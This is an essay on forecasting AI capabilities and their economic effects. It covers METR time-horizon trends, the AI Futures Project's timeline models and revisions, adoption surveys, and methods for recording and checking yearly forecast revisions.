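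The same arithmetic can reveal inconsistent forecasts. When LEAP surveyed its panel in the spring of 2026, the longest 80% METR time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert also gave eight hours only a 50% chance by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so even if "by 2030" means the first day of that year, each doubling would take about 29 months. These are medians of separate answers, and some experts may really expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, but anyone who does should explain why. The Mythos result came out before the survey closed and accounted for most of the growth that the experts had forecast for the year.

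#### How wide to make the range

A forecast of a measured number has to allow for noise in the measurement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% METR time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

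METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, the corresponding 60% interval spans roughly a factor of three. Cotra's forecast spans a factor of 2.7 from its 20th to its 80th percentile. Measurement error alone would have justified a range that wide, even before adding uncertainty about progress.

The noise gets worse as models improve. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on work that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot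 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If models improved quickly over the easier range, a trend line that includes it will be too steep for longer tasks.

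Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that the trend describes benchmark tasks, not work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. Naam has little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, and some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone. Still, a gap of two orders of magnitude is about seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months each. Anyone using benchmark trends to forecast effects on jobs should allow for a similar delay, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

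#### A scale that hides the compounding

The research group Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index by merging many benchmarks into one scale. The index looks easier to extrapolate because it rises in a roughly straight line. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The top score had been climbing by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 258 in six years. If the true rate were 15 points a year, it would reach 264, which seems a harmless difference.

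But nobody knows what a score of 258 would mean in practice, and converting it into a familiar measure such as revenue brings the compounding back. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Another 84 points would multiply it 400,000-fold. Even a company that started with $1 billion a year would end up with $400 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Either the index will rise more slowly or revenue will stop growing tenfold for every 15 points.

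### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty with the METR time horizon and added other measures. Its model simulates the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power used to train the leading AI, adjusted for better software. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Since August 2026 the group has done this in three ways, which it calls anchors.

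**Coding speed-up.** The forecaster estimates how much faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies, and how quickly that speed-up is growing. The forecaster uses these two numbers to calibrate the part of the model that combines human and AI labour. The model then gives the level at which AI could do the full range of coding tasks alone.

**Revenue.** The forecaster fits a curve linking capability to the leading developer's yearly revenue, then guesses the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder. The authors assume that revenue is now growing 5- to 7-fold a year. Anthropic's has been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expect that growth to slow soon.

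A forecaster using the METR time horizon estimates its current doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by only about six months. The group worries more that no finite horizon may correspond to an Automated Coder.

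Each author runs the model with each of the three anchors, then takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities, not of the dates. As an invented example, suppose the anchors give a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, and their weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. The combined probability is 0.50 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 40%, or 52.5%. The authors give coding speed-up the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what value it would have at the milestone, though they admit that the METR time horizon is easier to measure.

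Finally, each author adjusts the result by judgement. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because real progress since the scenario *AI 2027* pointed to an earlier date than the model did. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

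All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the anchors share the same simulation of effective compute and the same people guessed the inputs to all three. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

#### Working the simple version

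The group also published a one-line version of the speed-up method. It tracks the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1x means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one, and a speed-up of 20x at the milestone.

The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the same date as the authors' calculator. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter.

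| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today 4x | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today 1.04x | April 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up at the milestone 32x | September 2028 |

Every alternative in the table comes from the same post. 4x is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lowest figure from a METR study, as something like a floor. The milestone matters least, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling.

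The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so the excess over 1x grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues. But the 1.25x is a median among 30 heavy users, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

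Experiments could eventually replace these self-reports. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This figure compares two models on one task, so it can't be used as the total speed-up from AI. But repeating the experiment with each new model would give a growth rate that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

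One reader commented under the August post that no speed-up is large enough to prove that a company could do without its programmers. Simple arithmetic supports this. If AI does 95% of a programmer's work instantly and the human does the rest at the old pace, the speed-up is 1/0.05, or 20x. But if the company fired its programmers, no one would do the last 5%. The full model partly addresses this by simulating how AI takes over the remaining tasks, but the one-line version assumes that 20x is enough.

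Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and they brought their dates forward. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had put the chance of a figure that high in November at less than 4%.

### Adoption and the choice of measure

An AI that can do a job doesn't remove the job until employers use it. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt early, then numbers climb steeply as others copy them, and growth slows as fewer non-users remain. The standard formula for adoption at time *t* is *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed and *m* is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

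The ceiling on adoption is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose the share of working hours assisted by AI follows an S-curve from 4% in late 2024 to 18% six years later, in line with LEAP's median forecast for 2030. If AI can eventually assist in every working hour, the share reaches 77% by 2040. If the ceiling is 30%, perhaps because much of the work is physical, it reaches just under 30%. Both curves fit the same two points, so a forecaster has to argue for a ceiling from knowledge of the jobs rather than from the trend.

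Current figures also depend on what a survey counts. The Census Bureau figures come from *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), the Gallup figures from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the McKinsey figures from *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25% |
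| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A bank counts the same as a bakery in a survey of businesses, but far more in a survey of employees. Gallup's 53% includes someone who asked a chatbot for help three times last year. McKinsey asks whether AI has affected profit, which is a much tougher test than use. Its figure hasn't risen since the previous survey, even though use at work has.

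None of the surveys measures hours. If the 16% who use AI daily do so for two hours out of eight, and everyone else's use is negligible, AI assists in 4% of working hours. Depending on the measure, a forecaster could accurately say that adoption is past halfway or that it has barely begun. The choice of measure also limits how much the figure can grow, since the 53% cannot double but the 4% could grow many times over.

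LEAP's question about working hours shows how an uncertain baseline can affect forecasts. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that the current share was 2%, based on an early draft of a study. The range in a later draft was 1.6% to 6.6%, and they now use the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% may have had ninefold growth in mind, but growth from 4.1% to 18% is only a little over fourfold. That expert might have given a much higher figure if the panel had seen the later draft. The median expert's 25% point was 9%, so even fairly cautious answers imply that use will at least double from the corrected baseline.

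The median expert on LEAP also expects 15% of US adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% by 2040. For AI's share of US electricity, the medians are 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. Daily companionship use therefore doubles in the 2030s, while AI's share of electricity grows by about 70%, after growing about sevenfold by 2030. The electricity forecast looks like an S-curve that starts to flatten around 2030. It may also reflect the difficulty of building power stations, which doesn't limit chatbot use.

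### What economists expect to follow

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, separates capability from its effects more cleanly. It surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Participants first forecast US economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and repeated their economic forecasts assuming each scenario in turn.

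The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, and most people at most other tasks.

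The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year, against official and private baselines of about 2%. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year, and they expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be big changes, but growth was as fast after the Second World War, and the share of adults in the workforce was as low before women took paid jobs in large numbers.

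The survey asks for both kinds of forecast, which allows another check that a person's answers are consistent. As an invented example, suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.2% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast has to be 0.20 × 3.5% + 0.80 × 2.2%, or about 2.5%. If they also forecast 3% overall, they would have to change one of their answers. The check is exact for averages but only approximate for medians.

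Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI will arrive. This contradicts a common view that people who agreed about AI's capabilities would soon agree about its economic effects. It also suggests that forecasters who work hard on doubling times and then guess at adoption have their priorities wrong.

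The typing question shows why. Suppose there is a 90% chance that by 2030 AI can write nearly all code from a specification. Suppose also that the typing question has a 44% chance of resolving yes if AI can do this, and a 4% chance if it can't. These invented figures give the familiar total of 40% (0.90 × 44% + 0.10 × 4%). Raising the 90% to 99% lifts the total only to 44%, while raising the 44% to 60% lifts it to 54%. The chance of a yes if AI can write the code depends on how fast banks, defence contractors and thousands of other employers change the way they work.

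## Restating the forecast each year

By January 2027, anyone who forecast the typing question a year earlier will know more about how fast employers are changing, and can ask the question again. The yearly session has four steps:

1. Freeze last year's file, including the wording, the probabilities, the reasons and the date.
2. Forecast every open question again before looking at last year's numbers.
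3. Open the old file, compare the two sets of numbers and write down the reason for each change.
4. Add a new forecast for the date that is now six years away.

Once the file is frozen, corrections go in a dated note underneath and never replace the old text. Forecasters need this record because memory is unreliable. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland pieced together his and Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AGI would arrive, going back to 2018. His median moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 that summer. He writes that he forgets why he made both changes, though he can guess.

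The second step exists because someone who has just read "30%" will tend to write something close to 30%. Forecasters may remember the number anyway, but they can still work out a new one from its parts, such as the chance that AI can do the work and the chance that employers then use it. Last year's number may reflect good thinking, so forecasters can adjust the new one after comparing the two, as long as they keep both versions on file. Kokotajlo did something similar in August 2026, when he guessed the inputs to the AI Futures Project's model before the group calculated the dates. But Lifland chose his inputs after seeing results from the simple speed-up model.

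Forecasting blind also shows how much of a change is noise. In a comment on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster said their dates lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked and found them close to Lifland's. The forecaster said their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Forecasters can measure this noise by answering the same questions twice, two weeks apart. If the two answers typically differ by five points, a yearly change of four points needs no explanation.

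Cotra's March 2026 post shows how to record the reason for changing a forecast. Cotra repeats January's forecast of 24 hours for the METR time horizon, along with its range, then raises the guess to over 100 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The two forecasts are for slightly different things, though. METR's published figure could settle the January forecast, but the March forecast is for what METR would find if it could still measure such long tasks, and Cotra suspects it won't be able to.

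### Target years against forecast years

The 40% in the earlier tables came from one invented forecaster. The example now follows a second, who expects employers to move more slowly. This forecaster gives the typing question a 33% chance of resolving yes if AI can write the code, instead of 44%, so the total for January 2026 is 30% (0.90 × 33% + 0.10 × 4%). Each January, the forecaster restates all the old forecasts and adds one for a new date. All the numbers in the table are invented.

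| Forecast made in January | For Jan 2032 | For Jan 2033 | For Jan 2034 | For Jan 2035 | For Jan 2036 | For Jan 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | | | | | |
| 2027 | 45% | 52% | | | | |
| 2028 | 35% | 42% | 48% | | | |
| 2029 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 76% | | |
| 2030 | 80% | 85% | 88% | 90% | 91% | |
| 2031 | 90% | 93% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 2032 | resolves yes | | | | | |

In this invented history, coding agents improve faster than expected in 2026, so the forecaster raises the forecast for January 2032 to 45%. In the first survey, 28% of respondents type code to order, more than the forecaster had assumed, and the forecaster lowers the probability to 35%. In the next survey, the share is only 17%. It keeps falling as banks lift their bans on AI tools, so the forecaster raises the probability to 60%, then 80%, then 90%. The share is 3% in the January 2032 survey, and the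 judge rules that the event has happened.

Each row contains the forecasts from one session and shows how much difference the forecaster thinks extra time will make. In the January 2027 row, one more year adds seven points. The numbers should normally rise along a row, because a job that has disappeared seldom comes back. If they fall, the forecaster either made a mistake or has an unusual reason, which they should record.

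Each column contains every forecast of one event, so it shows how the forecaster's opinion changed. Statistical tests can check whether the size and direction of those changes are reasonable.

The last number in each row is the rolling six-year forecast, which goes 30%, 52%, 48%, 76%, 91%, 97%. It rises by 22 points between January 2026 and January 2027. The forecast in the 2032 column rose by 15 points, and moving the date to 2033 added the other seven. Readers can't see that split if a forecaster publishes only the newest six-year forecast each January.

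### Four causes of a change

A forecast can change because time has passed, new evidence has come in, the forecaster has adopted a new method, or the question has changed.

A forecaster can calculate how the passage of time alone changes a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability *F* that an event would happen by now and *G* that it would happen by the target date. If it hasn't happened and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability for the target date becomes (*G* − *F*) / (1 − *F*). The first invented forecaster gave an 11% chance that the share would drop below 5% by January 2029 and a 42% chance that it would do so by January 2032. If it hasn't by January 2029, the 42% becomes 0.31 / 0.89, or 35%. If it still hasn't by January 2031, the probability becomes 15%.

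A median arrival date moves later for the same reason. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + *F*) / 2. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2027, and his median was November 2027. If none exists by January, his new median should be the date by which he had given a 55% chance, probably a couple of months after November. Waiting alone can never make a median earlier, so an earlier median must have some other cause.

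The range needs restating along with the median. A reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog whether another year of data should make the group more certain, and the reply was that on average it should. But if AI turns out to be further away than the group thought, the group may become less certain, because the probability spreads over more years, and because the computing power and staff behind AI research will be growing more slowly by then.

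To separate new evidence from a new method, the forecaster can run the old method on the new data before switching. Here is an invented breakdown of the drop from 45% to 35% in January 2028:

- **Time:** the forecaster had given a 3% chance that the first survey would already show a share below 5%, and it didn't. That takes 45% to 43%.
- **Evidence:** putting the survey's 28% into last year's method takes 43% to 37%.
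- **Method:** forecasting banks, defence contractors and other employers separately takes 37% to 35%.
- **Question:** the wording hasn't changed, so this contributes nothing.

The order can affect the split, because the same data may change the forecast more under a new method. The order should therefore stay the same every year.

A forecaster who adjusts a model's output by judgement should record the model's date and the adjustment separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that its authors' final views rest only partly on their modelling. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about 18 months later than the model did. He put AGI about 18 months earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. If he had recorded only his final dates, nobody could tell later whether a new date came from a change in the model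 or in his opinion of it.

#### Willison's browser

Changing the question does the most damage, because it can make a forecaster seem to have moved in the wrong direction. Willison changed "a full web browser" to a production-grade one in his prediction for 2029, 22 days after the recording and 19 days after his post about it. He had assumed that building a browser with AI would take elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines of code. The coding company Cursor had used thousands of agents to write about 1.6 million lines for its attempt. The browser that changed Willison's mind was built by one agent in only 20,000 lines, and it displayed his blog correctly except for one missing image.

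Suppose, using invented figures, that he had given the original prediction 70%. After seeing the small browser, he might have raised that to 95% and given the production-grade version 60%. If a chart used one line labelled "AI-built browser" and switched from the original question to the harder one, it would show a fall from 70% to 60% in the month when he became more optimistic. He should have kept the original question open with its new probability and started a second line for the harder one. A browser that displays simple pages doesn't clearly count as "full", so someone may still have to judge the original question in 2029.

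### How two forecasters' dates moved

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they now define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's history. The April 2026 dates follow from their statement that their medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier. Kokotajlo's August date comes from a reader who quoted his forecast page in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Lifland's August date is an estimate, because he said only that the gap between their medians had stayed about the same.

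| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | | Question: date of a "point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland's first recorded date |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Evidence: AI beat Lifland's forecasts on maths and knowledge tests |
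| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Evidence: probably GPT-4, for Lifland |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Evidence: partly the views of people around Lifland |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Method and evidence: an early model, and high scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Method: the models published with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Method: corrections to the model, for Lifland |
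| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Evidence and method: slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Evidence: faster growth in METR time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | About four years after Kokotajlo | Method and question: new anchors, and no slowdown assumed |

The early entries in Kokotajlo's column are forecasts of several different events. In November 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return", which might not happen at the same time as AGI. His 2027 date from November 2023 was for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and his April 2025 date was for an "intelligence explosion". His biggest change, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, is therefore partly a change of question, though how large a part is unknown. The figures from 2025 onwards are safer to compare because the group had a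 written definition by then.

In 2021 the two men's medians were 31 years apart. The gap had shrunk to three years by April 2025 but hasn't closed since. A reader told Lifland and colleagues that the remaining gap was notable now that Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away, and Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. The earlier convergence doesn't show that either man was right, because by then they were working together and building the same models.

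Their dates for the Automated Coder need a table of their own.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Between January and August, Kokotajlo moved his dates for both AGI and the Automated Coder about two years earlier. But someone who compared his January date for AGI (December 2030) with his August date for the Automated Coder (November 2027) would think he had moved his forecast three years earlier.

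### What the newspapers compared

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to the introduction of their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The forecast also gives an 82% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

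The group's website also displayed a third kind of date, the model's output when every input is at its median. This can differ a lot from the median of the model's own simulations. Suppose AGI requires three steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so the median inputs give a total of three years. But the chance that all three steps are quick is only 0.6³, or 22%. There is a 43% chance that exactly one is slow, which makes seven years both the median and the most likely total. A scenario written one period at a time, as *AI 2027* was, can come out too early in the same way if its writers choose the most likely next step each time.

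After the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output for median inputs. The articles implied that the resulting dates were Kokotajlo's, but they came from Lifland's inputs, which the website showed by default. The *Post* also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

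The headlines were right that the forecast had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median makes the delay look like about three and a half years, and attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo makes it look longer still. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

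The two measures can even move in opposite directions. According to the reader who quoted Kokotajlo's August forecast, his most likely year for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. But his median had moved earlier since April, so a journalist could have reported either a delay or an acceleration.

The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was December 2028, a month after his median for AGI. The order looks wrong, because an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything should already be able to replace researchers. The discrepancy is tiny, but comparing forecasts from a single session can catch mistakes like this.

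### The switch to unslowed progress

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without governments intervening to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had been leaving slowdowns out.

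Forecasts that assume no slowdown give earlier dates. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is November 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown before then, and that a slowdown would leave only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by that date. The overall chance would then fall from 50% to 42%, so a median that allowed for slowdowns would be later.

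Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier between April and August. Over the same period, the group switched to assuming unslowed progress. The switch could explain a good part of the change for an author who had previously allowed for slowdowns, but none of it for one who had already assumed unslowed progress. The group didn't say which author had done which, so the August dates have to start a new series. The group could have avoided this break by publishing the August dates both with and without the new assumption. It also edited its supporting documents to match the new policy, whereas adding a dated note would have kept the old wording available.

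The next revision, in November, changed the milestone again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would make a company prefer to do without human researchers. This change was easier to follow because Lifland and colleagues gave the earlier figure for comparison. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, compared with Kokotajlo's 23% in August.

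They also nearly separated the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new method. They kept the August model and its ranges of inputs, and selected only the simulations that matched METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was then February 2027. A simpler new method, which extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, gave July or September 2027. The new evidence was therefore enough to bring the date forward under the old method.

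Other forecasters, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revised their views at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* and described them as responses to the same METR report. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the revisions will be wrong too, so they don't each count as separate confirmation.

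### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP first repeated a question in April and May 2026, about nine months after asking it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panellists spread their probability over the levels, which gives each person an expected level, so someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 is at 7.5.

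The institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. Comparing the same people avoids shifts in the average that come from a change in who answers rather than from anyone changing their mind. But it leaves out about a third of the panel's 399 experts and superforecasters, whose views may have moved differently.

| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
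|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, the level they most often rated most likely rose from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century. The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Both sets of forecasts were for 2040, so a change of date can't explain the increase, and the nine months between them were a small part of a horizon of about 15 years.

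Individual answers moved more than the averages did, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people moved up that far and 29 moved down. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so these are big changes of mind for nine months, unless some panellists read the scale differently the second time. Asking some of them the question twice within a month would show how much of the movement is noise.

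## Testing whether the yearly revisions are sound

On the typing question, the second invented forecaster went from 30% to 45%, down to 35%, and then up to 90%. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the revisions were sensible reactions to news or changes of mood. Statisticians and economists have devised tests that work even if nobody knows the right probability in any given year. They all rest on the rule that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

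### Why revisions should average zero

Suppose that in January 2026 the forecaster imagines three ways the year could go. The numbers are invented.

| Coding agents in 2026 | Chance | Forecast in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve faster than expected | 30% | 45% |
| Improve about as expected | 40% | 30% |
| Improve more slowly | 30% | 15% |

The weighted average is 0.30 × 45% + 0.40 × 30% + 0.30 × 15%, or 30%, which is the forecast for January 2026. The two must match because the question can resolve yes after a fast, ordinary or slow year, and each product is the chance of one kind of year followed by a yes. In general, if the evidence turns out in way *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>* and would then justify a forecast of *p<sub>i</sub>*, today's forecast must be the sum of the *q<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

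Filling in such a table is a good exercise for the January session. If the forecaster had written 60%, 40% and 20% in the last column, the average would be 40%. Then either today's forecast should be 40% or one of those numbers is wrong. Someone who writes "30%, but I expect to be higher next year" has made the same mistake.

Under the rule, a forecaster can be almost sure that next year's number will be lower, as long as there is a small chance of a rise big enough to balance the likely fall. The common summary, that forecasters can't predict the direction of their own revisions, is therefore slightly too strong.

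Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, proved that the rule is equivalent to calibration if the outcome is counted as the last forecast. A series of forecasts of one event is then a martingale exactly when each forecast is calibrated given all the earlier ones. The outcome has to be included because someone who forecasts 30% every January never makes a predictable revision, even if 30% is a bad forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to use all the available evidence, but has to keep using whatever went into the earlier forecasts, so someone who forgets the 2027 survey when forecasting in 2028 breaks the rule.

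The rule also covers forecasts of a quantity. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) treats the martingale as the "gold standard" for how forecasts of a quantity such as demand for holiday gifts should change as the date approaches, and points out that the probabilities taken from such forecasts must then be martingales too. The probabilities that the share of people typing code to order will be below 20%, 10% and 5% should therefore each pass the test. Medians are an exception, which matters a great deal for AI forecasts because forecasters so often publish a median arrival date.

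### A date that recedes for ever

The invented example of Jensen Huang again gives him a 10% chance each year of handing over the running of Nvidia. In January 2026, the chance that he does so within six years is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 46.9%. If he stays through 2026, the chance for the same end date falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. If he leaves during 2026, it rises to 100%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 0.9 × 41.0% + 0.1 × 100%, or 46.9%, which matches the original forecast. The forecaster has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast by 5.9 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 53.1, so the expected change is zero.

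Huang has a 53% chance of staying for all six years. If he does, a forecaster who knew the exact odds would lower the forecast six times in a row.

The median date for Huang's departure moves back a year for every year he stays. The chance that he is still in charge after *t* years is 0.9^*t*, which reaches one half at 6.6 years, so in January 2026 the median is the summer of 2032. If he stays through 2026, he is as likely to leave in any coming year as he was before, so the median is again 6.6 years away, in the summer of 2033. If he is still in charge in January 2036, the median will be the summer of 2042, and the forecaster will have moved the date back ten years in ten years without making a mistake.

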